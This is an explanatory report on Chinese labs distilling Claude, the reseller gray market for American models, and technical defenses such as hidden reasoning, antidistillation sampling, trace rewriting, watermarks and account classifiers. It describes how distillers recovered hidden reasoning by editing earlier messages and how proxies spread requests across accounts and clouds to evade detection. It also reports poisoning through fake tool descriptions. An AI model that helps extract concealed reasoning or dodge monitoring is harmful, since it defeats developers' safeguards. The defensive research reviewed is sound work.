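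DeepSeek was more selective. According to Anthropic, it checked incoming requests for signs that they came from other developers' programming tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or the open-source OpenCode, and forwarded those from selected users. Programming agents suit distillation because their sessions supply the long, multi-step examples that R1's training set largely lacked.

Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models, served its customers with its own models but saved their sessions and later ran them through Claude to generate training data. Xiaomi had offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro and then extended it, and most of the traffic to Claude began as the extended trial was ending. Anthropic suggests that the free offer may have been a way to collect requests from programmers around the world. The timing does not establish this, since companies offer free trials for many reasons.

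All three companies would have gained realistic requests, which Lambert describes as often harder to obtain than the answers. Moonshot and DeepSeek would also have needed less of their own compute to answer users, even without training a model, because the requests they forwarded to Claude ran on Anthropic's chips. The known scale is small. Moonshot's 300,000 requests come to about 30,000 a day, and Anthropic does not say what share of Moonshot's customers they represent.

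The practice could also distort outsiders' impressions of Chinese models, because someone who tests Kimi through Moonshot's online service might credit it with Claude's answers. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), an article from Taiwan, makes this point and notes that outsiders can instead test models whose parameters are public. A tester who runs the downloaded model on separate hardware knows which model wrote the answers.

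Forwarding exposed the customers' data to Anthropic. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had given Kimi surveillance records about a person in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded requests containing working passwords for a Russian government database, and others from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force. Anthropic says in one place that the companies acted without their users' knowledge, but elsewhere it says only that this is likely for DeepSeek and that it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers.

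Others could confirm these examples more easily than any other part of the September report, because the customers know what they sent, and Moonshot and DeepSeek should have records of which model answered. None of them has published anything that confirms or contradicts Anthropic's account.

### From exchanges to tokens

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the amount of training data, because an exchange may contain a single word or a long program. In February, Lambert made a rough estimate in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax's roughly 16 million combined exchanges contained a rounded total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He considered this enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training.

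Applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, the same range gives

151 × 10⁶ × 9,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² tokens

151 × 10⁶ × 25,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹² tokens.

That is 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 70 to 190 times as many as in the fine-tuning set for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. It would equal 4 to 12 percent of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train its larger V4 model.

These totals could greatly exaggerate what Alibaba obtained. When a model works as an agent, each request usually includes everything that has happened in the session so far, and a simple count includes the same text again and again. Suppose a programming session starts with s tokens of instructions and code. At each of n steps, Claude writes w tokens, and Claude's writing together with the results from its tools adds a tokens to the session. The total across all the exchanges is

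n × s + a × n(n − 1)/2 + n × w.

If a session starts with 5,000 tokens and runs for 40 steps, and at each step Claude writes 300 tokens and the tools return 500, the total is 200,000 + 624,000 + 12,000 = 836,000 tokens. This averages 20,900 tokens per exchange, which is within Lambert's range. The session contains only 37,000 tokens of distinct text, of which Claude wrote 12,000.

If all of Alibaba's exchanges were like this, Claude would have written about 45 billion tokens for it, a little over twice the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. The real figure is probably higher, because Alibaba sought written reasoning, which is longer. At 2,000 tokens per response, the total would be about 300 billion. Anthropic has not published the average response length, so the total can't be worked out from the number of exchanges.

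Much of the model output a company collects is also never used as an example for its own model to imitate. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June cleaned text that Zhipu had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude grade answers to cybersecurity problems from another American company's model. Counting tokens can therefore understate the value of some exchanges, such as one-word grades, and overstate the value of others.

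A developer also discards many of the responses it could train on. One company tried more than 12,000 requests while looking for ways to extract the reasoning that Anthropic hides. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. According to Anthropic, several other companies sometimes recovered hidden reasoning too. Their access to this reasoning matters more than the volume of responses because reasoning traces are such useful training data. It also weakens one reason for doubting that R1 copied o1, which was that OpenAI hid o1's traces.

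### Was DeepSeek's use too small to matter?

Lambert criticized the February disclosure most strongly for its treatment of DeepSeek. He thought Anthropic had listed the company first because Americans knew its name, although DeepSeek had made only 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges. He called that number barely enough for a substantial experiment and expected it to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He wrote that the work had probably involved a small team and that much of the company may not have known about it.

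DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few for a general training set but would be many for a narrow one. The s1 group improved a model's mathematics with 1,000 examples, and 150,000 is almost a fifth of the number DeepSeek used to train its R1 student models. Anthropic later said that its own research found significant gains in programming, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the companies collected. It did not publish those experiments, name the student model or say how many exchanges it used. Lambert's judgment still seems reasonable for February because DeepSeek's exchanges served several purposes, including grading and rewriting.

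The September figure is much harder to dismiss. DeepSeek made 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, about 80 times the February total of 150,000. Even at 1,000 tokens of useful text per exchange, they would total 12 billion tokens, nearly three times the training set for the models distilled from R1.

Part of the increase may be due to better detection, since Anthropic strengthened its systems during the year. An unknown share of the 12.1 million was forwarded customer requests, which DeepSeek might have wanted to answer well whether or not it trained on them. The exchanges made in July are also not evidence that the earlier ones had any effect. If Anthropic's attribution is right, the new figure shows that DeepSeek had become a heavy user of Claude.

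### Replies from the companies and from Beijing

The accused companies have said very little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry made outside office hours, according to 林. The companies have thus neither confirmed nor disputed Anthropic's specific figures. A company might stay silent because the accusation is true, to protect contracts or customers, or because its government is already responding.

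The Chinese government's first direct response concerned a separate American accusation. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that on July 22 the White House alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released six days earlier. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The two statements are compatible if the ministry meant that Chinese companies distill their own or openly available models, as many do.

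Anthropic's later report does not support the White House's claim that Moonshot distilled Fable. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or its more capable Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. It describes Moonshot as obtaining reasoning from Opus, so the public evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude concerns Opus rather than Fable. The White House may have had other evidence.

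Chinese regulators have taken at least part of the September report seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites people with knowledge of the matter who say the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is investigating both companies. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. It had not decided on any penalty by September 22, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly.

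The regulator is concerned that Chinese users' data may have reached an American company, and it has little reason to investigate whether Anthropic lost anything. But it would still have to find out whether DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude, and it can question their employees about systems that Anthropic can observe only through the requests it receives.

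## The resale market for American models in China

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but resellers do. Their customers include students, programmers and start-ups as well as the large laboratories that Anthropic has accused of distillation. The resellers' proxy services, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations" (中转站), forward requests to Claude from servers abroad and accept payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. In Haidian, Beijing's university district, six of about 30 tenants in one office building sell access to Claude, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

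### From country blocks to identity checks

A customer needs a phone number, payment card and billing address from outside China to open an account, and a Chinese company with a foreign office can easily provide them. Ant Financial gave employees corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore business, according to people cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to get Claude. Anthropic then barred any company more than half owned by businesses based in unsupported regions.

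In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Signs of resale, or of use from a country such as China, can trigger the check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it. A week later, Osawa wrote in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that big Chinese technology companies and start-ups had been getting around the earlier rules, and that this might soon change.

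### Suppliers, resellers and customers

The fullest account of the market is an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026. It draws partly on informal conversations and public discussions among developers, so many of its details are hard to check. Qian found that most businesses in the market handle only one or two steps. Account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, and other suppliers provide phone numbers and payment cards. To pass identity checks, some suppliers forge documents and others recruit real people in poorer countries. The proxy services spread their customers' requests over these accounts and replace any accounts that Anthropic bans. They sell to individual programmers, companies, app makers and smaller resellers.

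This division of labor makes the market hard to break up. When Anthropic bans a proxy's accounts, the merchants still have others to sell and the customers still want Claude. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Starting a proxy service also takes little money or expertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, identified 17 services. Eleven ran on freely available software, and 15 were run by individuals who gave no verifiable identity. Four had closed by the time the study appeared.

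Some operators are much larger. CNAS found a Claude reseller with more than 50,000 transactions on Chinese shopping platforms. Another company, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. It also claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, though this claim may be just advertising.

Most customers probably have no interest in distillation. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* cites engineers and academics who said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Some of these customers also use Claude heavily. Anthropic found that a Chinese studio that ran dating apps with fake profiles had used resellers to generate about 2.36 million Claude messages in two weeks. Heavy traffic from a proxy service is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory is behind it.

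### How resellers undercut the official price

Resellers commonly charge one yuan for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is an 86 percent discount, within the 70 to 90 percent range that Qian reports. Developers call the business model "one fish, three meals" (一鱼三吃) because the reseller can profit from selling access, cheating the customer and selling the customer's conversations.

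Access is cheap partly because resellers collect free trial credits, buy other people's unused quotas and exploit discounts meant for companies and universities. Some of this may be technically legal, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Resellers also split one flat-rate subscription among several customers. Others use accounts opened with stolen cards, which cost them almost nothing. Qian could not establish how common this is.

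Suppose a $200 monthly subscription allows as much use as $2,000 of API tokens. A reseller charging one yuan per dollar of tokens would collect about $286 and make a profit without cheating anyone or keeping any conversations. At 5 percent of the official price, the lowest Qian mentions, the reseller would collect $100 and lose money unless it had another source of income. Several Chinese developers say resellers make their real profit from saved conversations, which may be true, but the usual discount does not prove it.

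Customers can also pay for more tokens than they use. For *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to 20 resellers and to the official APIs. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. On a request of 2,000 tokens, even the smallest surplus would triple the charge for input. The researchers could check account balances at six services, one of which charged for the extra tokens. They could not tell whether it had added hidden text to the requests or inflated the count.

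### When the model is not the one advertised

A reseller can also save money by sending requests to a cheaper model and labeling the answers as Claude's or GPT-5's. The CISPA researchers tested for this between September and December 2025 by requesting eight models from each of three popular services and comparing the answers with those from the official APIs. They chose the three from the 17 services they had found by searching the published code of academic papers, and 187 of those papers had used one of the services.

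The largest gap was on MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent correctly through the official API and about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. This result probably isn't evidence that resellers swap models, though Qian cites it as such. Zhang and colleagues also ran an identification test, which compares a model's answers to set questions with those of known models, and the answers from all three resellers matched those of the real Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

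The evidence of swapping comes from other models. Of the 24 combinations of model and reseller, 11 failed the identification test. For example, one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" most resembled Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B. Some matches are doubtful. At two resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled a Chinese model with 9 billion parameters, yet it scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on the AIME 2025 math exam, far too high for a model that small. The test may have misidentified the model, or the resellers may have swapped only some requests.

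The CISPA study found no relation between a reseller's price and the accuracy of its answers, but it covered only three resellers and could easily have missed a relation. Wu and colleagues tested a larger sample, in which 7 of 10 cheap resellers behaved differently from the official model, compared with 2 of 10 that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

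If a seller swaps models, a laboratory that buys saved conversations as training data may pay for Claude's answers and receive those of a small Chinese model, perhaps even its own. A quick test of the seller's service might not reveal the swap. Qwen2.5-7B scored within 2 points of GPT-4o-mini on the science questions of GPQA, but it scored 3 percent on AIME 2025 compared with GPT-4o-mini's 14 percent. The difference showed mainly on hard problems, where a stronger teacher is most useful.

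A buyer can run code and keep what works, whichever model wrote it, but legal or medical advice is much harder to check. With reduced reasoning, the answers come from the right model but may lack the intermediate steps, which made a large difference to the student model in Jiang's math experiment.

### Saved conversations as training data

A proxy service that forwards requests can save everything that passes through it. Suppose a programmer in Shenzhen asks Claude to find out why a payment program charges some customers twice. Claude reads the files, changes one and runs the tests, which fail. It then tries a different change that works, and the programmer accepts it. The saved session contains a realistic task, a mistake, its correction and a sign that the result was good. A laboratory would have to work hard to invent thousands of tasks like this.

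If the laboratory buys the session from the reseller, it never sends Claude a request, so Anthropic sees only a programmer fixing a payment program. The methods that exposed other campaigns, such as tracing accounts to a laboratory's staff or finding thousands of variations on one prompt, would reveal nothing. Even if Anthropic later banned the account, the reseller would still have its copy of the session and could sell it to several laboratories.

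In May, Qian described the systematic sale of these logs as unverified, though collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear source were circulating on Hugging Face. Anthropic's September report named SenseTime as a buyer but gave no price or quantity, so the size of the trade is still unknown. Testing the resellers cannot reveal it because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a service can store a conversation and still return a correct answer.

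Logs also have drawbacks as training data. The buyer does not choose the questions, many of which will be trivial. Anthropic shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, so the log of an ordinary session lacks the full trace. According to Anthropic, Moonshot recovered full traces from saved exchanges by sending material from them back to Claude, but that creates new requests, which Anthropic might detect.

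### What each party can see

CNAS groups the signs of a distillation campaign into four kinds: the prompts, the customer's identity, the network address and the pattern of use over time. The companies that handle a request see different combinations of these signs, and some have little reason to look for them.

| Party | What it can see | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | All four, on its own API | It may see little or nothing of requests made through a cloud provider |
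| Cloud provider | All four, for the models it runs | It promises customers privacy, and loses less than the developer if someone copies a model |
| Routing service | Which customer sent each request | It earns money from volume and has no duty to tell the developer |
| Proxy service | Often all four | Its business depends on hiding its customers |

Routing services such as OpenRouter give programmers a single connection to many companies' models. They are legitimate businesses, but they can forward requests under their own credentials, so a request from a Chinese laboratory looks to the model's developer like any other from that service. A laboratory can also run free routing software on its own computers, in which case no outside company knows who the customer is.

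Suppose a laboratory collects answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by sending 90,000 similar requests a day from 3,000 accounts. Each account sends 30, no more than a busy programmer might. The laboratory divides the accounts equally among OpenAI's API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services, so each company sees 30,000 requests from 1,000 accounts. If each company investigates only when at least 2,000 accounts send similar requests on the same day, none of them will investigate, even though the campaign uses 3,000 accounts.

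Amazon could not share its third of the prompts with OpenAI, because it promises customers that it does not share their inputs or the model's outputs with model providers. CNAS suggests that the companies instead exchange hashes, short codes that are computed from the prompts but do not reveal their text. An ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, so the companies would need a kind that gives similar prompts similar codes.

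Proxies already split requests this way. Fortune (2026) reports that one proxy network described by Anthropic spread its requests across different API keys and cloud providers. Proxies also mix customers within an account. In one case, Anthropic traced what looked like a single user to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. A proxy cannot hide the prompts, since it has to send them to the model, but it can make it very hard to tell which ones came from the same customer.

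### Whether enforcement can shrink the market

In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) argues that the market is too profitable to dismantle. Ordinary users finance it and the logs are a by-product, so it would survive even if every laboratory stopped buying the logs. Uren expects resellers to adapt to any restriction except a ban on everyone's access. He sees more promise in penalties against named Chinese companies, but doubts that the US government would risk its trade relations with China to impose them.

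He is probably right about dismantling the market. But Anthropic would also benefit if large-scale collection became slower and more expensive, and identity checks might help with that. Qian mentions an earlier black market for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, where iris scans sold for under $30. If a verified identity for Claude also cost $30, nobody would buy one to collect Anthropic's $5 free credit, and the first month of a shared $200 subscription would cost 15 percent more.

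Verification would add little to a large laboratory's costs. At $30 each, verifying the 3,500 accounts that Alibaba used at its peak would cost $105,000. At 3 million exchanges a day, that is a third of a cent per exchange if the accounts last ten days, and 3.5 cents if Anthropic bans them after one. Live checks may cost far more than $30 to defeat, and recruiting thousands of people takes time. Still, the calculation suggests that a check does little against a large laboratory unless Anthropic also finds and bans the accounts quickly.

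Action against the largest operators could hurt laboratories more than ordinary customers, because a laboratory collecting millions of exchanges a day needs a supplier with thousands of working accounts, while a student can put up with a small reseller that often fails. Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to the organization behind them and act against it as a whole. The results so far are mixed, since Alibaba soon found other accounts and MiniMax had its own proxy service.

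The evidence since July suggests that access has continued despite the stricter checks. Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek more than 12 million exchanges made during two weeks of July, about three months after the checks began. In November, Wu and colleagues reported on 20 services selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, ten of them below the official price. They tested only English-language services and did so from the United States, so their results are weak evidence about prices in China. Qian's figures for China date from May, a few weeks after the checks began, and include no comparison with earlier prices. Advertised prices might not reveal the effect of the checks anyway, because a reseller whose accounts become more expensive can keep its price the same and send more requests to a cheaper model.

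## Technical defenses against distillation

Identity checks and bans are meant to keep distillers away from a model. Its developer can also try to make the model's answers less useful as training data, or easier to recognize later in another company's model. But an answer that helps a customer usually makes a good training example too. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who asks a model to prove a theorem. The researcher needs every step of the proof, and so does a distiller who wants to teach a student model to prove theorems. Leaving steps out makes the answer less useful to both of them.

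In *DistillGuard*, Jiang measured this conflict by altering the answers of a teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, in nine ways and training the same student on each version. One of the alterations was removing the teacher's reasoning steps. The table gives results for the strongest form of each defense. The last column gives the score of the teacher's altered answers, which are what a paying customer would get.

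| Defense | Student, math | Student, programming | Teacher, math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing by another model | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| Deliberate errors in 30 percent of answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Removing the working | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Most of these defenses harmed the customer more than the student. The deliberate errors lowered the teacher's math score by 18 points and the student's by about 1, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that students learn almost as well from reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Paraphrasing also broke some of the teacher's programs, lowering its programming score from 98.8 to 87.2 percent.

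Removing the working was the only change that hurt the student much, and it did so only in math. The teacher's 12.6 percent is puzzling, though, because Jiang removed the working after the teacher had finished writing, which should leave a correct final answer correct. If the removal also damaged many final answers, the student's low score partly reflects faulty data. Commercial models that hide their reasoning still deliver a complete answer, so their customers lose much less than the 12.6 percent suggests.

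### Withholding the reasoning

OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning traces since o1. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI gives API customers a model-written summary instead, and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. If the question is when a train arrives that leaves at 9:40 and travels for 85 minutes, the summary might read "added the journey time in two parts". This tells the customer roughly how the model proceeded but omits the numbers that a student model would learn from. Many providers have also stopped returning token probabilities.

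Summaries give a programmer less information about why an agent deleted a file, though they don't affect a customer who only wants the arrival time. They can also protect people, because they make a model less likely to reveal passwords it has memorized.

Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but says that several Chinese companies sometimes recovered it. Distillers often edited the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. One of Anthropic's responses was "preserved thinking", introduced with Fable 5.1, which prevents new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before the reasoning. This could inconvenience honest developers, who may want to shorten old messages in a long session to save money. Anthropic has not published any measurement of how well preserved thinking works.

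The summaries may also contain enough information for distillation. Javaheri and colleagues found that after further reinforcement learning, students trained on summaries did about as well as those trained on full traces. They tested only math and students of up to 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for other tasks or larger models. But it casts doubt on most earlier tests of defenses, which measured the student right after distillation. A company that distills a competitor's model will almost certainly continue with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1. According to Javaheri and colleagues, the earlier tests with this problem include one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

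### Altering the text

A developer can also try to change the text so that it still helps a reader but harms a model that trains on it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the teacher is choosing each token. They don't know which student the distiller will train, so they use a small proxy model in its place. Let θ be the proxy's parameters and g the direction in which changing them worsens its math fastest. For each possible next token x, they compute

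Δ(x) = [ln p(x; θ + εg) − ln p(x; θ)] / ε,

where p is the proxy's probability for the token and ε is a small number. The parameters θ + εg describe a copy of the proxy that is slightly worse at math. If this copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, Δ is positive, and training on that token would push the proxy toward the worse copy. The teacher then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

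exp(ln p_teacher(x) / T + λΔ(x)),

where T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose that T is 1 and the teacher gives "so" 60 percent, "then" 30 percent and "perhaps" 10 percent. If λΔ is −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for these words, their new probabilities are 44, 36 and 20 percent.

Savani and colleagues made students do worse than if they had never trained on the teacher's answers, while the teacher still solved 70 percent of its math problems. Raising the temperature alone did the same only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent. The proxy model that stood in for the student was a Qwen model and the actual student was a Llama model, so the developer doesn't need to know the student's model family.

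The teacher's accuracy understates how much the method worsens answers for customers. At about 71 percent accuracy, the teacher began one answer about a painter's sales with stray words such as "fiber" and a statement that its main role was to provide "XML-RPC requests", then solved the problem correctly. Few customers would pay for answers like that. The method also has to run the proxy twice for every token.

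A less disruptive option is to let the teacher finish and have a second model rewrite its reasoning. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) instructed the second model to keep the answer correct and the text coherent but make the trace poor training data. They improved the instruction automatically by testing variants on proxy students. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20 percent on both GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and the harder MATH, up to 61 percent lower than with the original traces. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 percent on GSM8K and 22 percent on MATH.

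The improvement came from using a much larger model as the rewriter. It had about 120 billion parameters to the teacher's 7 billion, so it corrected many of the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting, and would have to pay for a second model to process every answer.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai et al., 2026) proposes a defense that does not lower the quality of any answer. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, using fresh random numbers for each answer. The defense sorts requests by topic and reuses the random numbers across accounts. For instance, one customer's third question about quadratic equations would get the same random numbers as another customer's third question about them. Within a single account, answers still vary as much as before and are just as likely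 to be right, so the customer notices no difference, but a distiller who sends similar questions from 50 accounts gets 50 similar answers.

In the simplest version, every account receives the same nth answer. With K accounts and T requests per account, the theoretical limit on the student's error from limited data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). For 50 accounts, the limit is about seven times as large because the other 49 accounts add nothing. The measured effect in language models was smaller, as the table shows.

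| Test | Student | Before distillation | Ordinary answers | Answers with shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

Diao and colleagues tested a defense that uses shared random numbers to make a model's answers less varied. Student models still kept between 56 and 81 percent of their improvement, even though the test favored the defense by sending each question in ten different wordings, which produced many near-duplicate answers. Diao and colleagues expect the defense to protect less against a distiller who asks about a wide range of topics. They also suggest separate access for universities that test a model from many accounts, since the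 defense would make the answers they get less varied too.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, alter only the answers sent to accounts that the developer already suspects. They change the teacher's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. First they have the teacher solve 200 problems plainly and again in an odd style, such as trying a wrong method first or digressing to an unrelated subject. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. When a suspect account sends a request, they replace each activation x in selected layers with

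x′ = x + α‖x‖v,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and α, the strength, is between 0.03 and 0.1. The teacher then writes in the odd style without any instruction to do so.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that the teacher's accuracy changed little, while the students' fell by roughly 6 to 12 percent. The method is fast, with the teacher taking 236 seconds to answer 20 math problems, compared with 200 seconds without a defense and 719 with antidistillation sampling. But the students' accuracy fell markedly only when at least 75 percent of their training answers were in an odd style. With half or fewer, they did about as well as without the defense, so for it to work, the developer must already recognize most of the distiller's requests.

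At least one company seems to have used a form of poisoning. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of Claude Code's source code, which revealed that Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of made-up tools to some sessions. A student trained on such sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. The leaked code doesn't show whether this ever harmed a student model.

### Testing against a stronger adversary

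Whether a defense works depends on what the distiller can do to counter it. Libon and colleagues argue that every test should state how many requests the distiller can send, how many different prompts it has, and what the API allows it to do and see. In most tests, including Jiang's, the distiller sends each prompt once and trains on the text unaltered. A defense that failed in Jiang's testing would therefore probably do even worse against a more careful distiller.

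Libon and colleagues repeated the test of antidistillation sampling with the same models. Against the usual weak adversary, the defense lowered the student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by 20 percent. They then allowed the distiller to clean up the collected text and send more requests. At the defense's milder settings, doubling the number of requests reduced the student's drop in accuracy to a few percent. Published figures for this drop therefore depend as much on the assumed adversary as on the defense.

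The extra requests may not look suspicious, because honest customers would send more too. If each answer is correct with probability a and attempts are independent, a customer needs 1/a attempts on average to get a correct one, or about 1.4 attempts per question at 70 percent accuracy. The more a defense lowers accuracy, the more requests a developer has to accept as normal. Libon and colleagues gave the distiller about as many requests as an honest customer would need, and at the stronger settings the student recovered almost completely.

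Reinforcement learning further weakens antidistillation sampling. Javaheri and colleagues found that it almost eliminated the harm to the student model at settings that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10 and 30 percent. The harm persisted only at a setting that lowered it by 86 percent, and no company could sell a teacher model with that large a loss in accuracy.

Trace rewriting has held up better so far. When Ma and colleagues used a small tool to paraphrase the rewritten traces before training, the students did even worse. But Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that although a similar tool also failed against their own defense, a capable language model could undo it. Trace rewriting's strong results remain provisional until someone tests it against a capable model.

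These experiments are also limited because their student language models had at most 8 billion parameters and most of the tests were in math. There is much less evidence about long programming sessions, which many of the campaigns against Claude targeted.

### Watermarks

A developer that can't prevent distillation may still be able to detect it afterward. A common kind of watermark uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes the green ones slightly more likely. If "large" is green and "big" is red, the model writes "large" a little more often than it otherwise would. Readers won't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

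A student model inherits the watermark because fine-tuning teaches it to reproduce the teacher's word choices, including the bias that forms the watermark. Sander and colleagues called such watermarks "radioactive" in 2024. According to Diao and colleagues' summary of that work, traces remain detectable in a student even if only a small fraction of its training text was watermarked.

Detecting a faint trace can take a lot of text. Suppose that half of all tokens are green in ordinary writing and 51 percent are green in the student's. If the tokens were independent, the excess in a sample of n tokens, measured in standard deviations, would be

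z = (0.51 − 0.50) / √(0.25 / n) = 0.02√n.

In a test for a green-token watermark, twenty answers of 200 tokens each give z = 1.3, which could easily be chance. With 40,000 tokens, z reaches 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. This may be why Ma and colleagues never detected the watermark in two Llama students when they asked 20 questions, though they detected it in a Qwen student in 88 percent of trials. The watermark also lowered the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.8 to 71.2 percent.

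Their own watermark needs fewer questions. In 10 percent of the teacher's traces, they insert a statement linking a secret trigger to an arbitrary target, then check whether the student has learned the link. With 20 questions, they detected the link in at least 99 percent of trials and had false alarms in at most 2 percent. The watermark did not reduce the teacher's accuracy, but customers would find an irrelevant statement in one trace out of ten.

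Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, hide the mark in how a model phrases its conclusions. They fine-tune the teacher to use particular sentence structures when it answers questions in one subject, such as medical diagnosis. Any model might use one of these structures by chance, so they count matches over M answers and set the threshold at

M × p₀ + √((M / 2) × ln(1 / α)).

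Here p₀ is the highest plausible rate of chance matches, 2.95 percent in the tests, and α is the acceptable risk of wrongly accusing a model. For 100 answers and a risk of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is 21.5, rounded up to 22. A model with more than 22 matches fails the test. One student model failed even though only 5 percent of its training data came from the marked subject.

A watermark match is good evidence that a student learned from the teacher's text, but it doesn't show how the student's developer got that text. The developer could have trained on purchased conversations or web pages without ever sending a request to the teacher. The teacher's owner could use a separate watermark key for suspected accounts to link a student to them, but a reseller might still have passed the answers on. Watermarks are also useless when a distiller wants only a grade or the word "discard", because such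 answers are too short to carry one.

### Monitoring and false alarms

A developer can look for signs of distillation in the requests it receives, whatever the distiller does with the answers. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that separate suspicious requests or accounts from ordinary ones, and strengthened them when it launched Fable 5. It also looks for technical signs that accounts belong to the same reseller or organization. When it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. Anthropic has not said what share of distillers it catches or how many honest customers it flags by mistake.

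Mistakes matter a great deal because distillers are rare. Let b be the share of accounts that belong to distillers, r the share of those that a classifier flags, and f the share of honest accounts that it flags. Of all flagged accounts, the share that really belong to distillers is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 10 million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to distillers. The classifier flags 90 percent of the distillers' accounts and 1 percent of the others. The developer then checks which flagged accounts share a payment method or network with other suspicious accounts, and finds that 80 percent of the distillers' flagged accounts do, compared with 0.5 percent of the honest flagged accounts.

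| Accounts | Distillers | Others | Distillers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 0.05% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 4,500 | 99,950 | 4.3% |
| Also linked to suspicious accounts | 3,600 | 500 | 88% |

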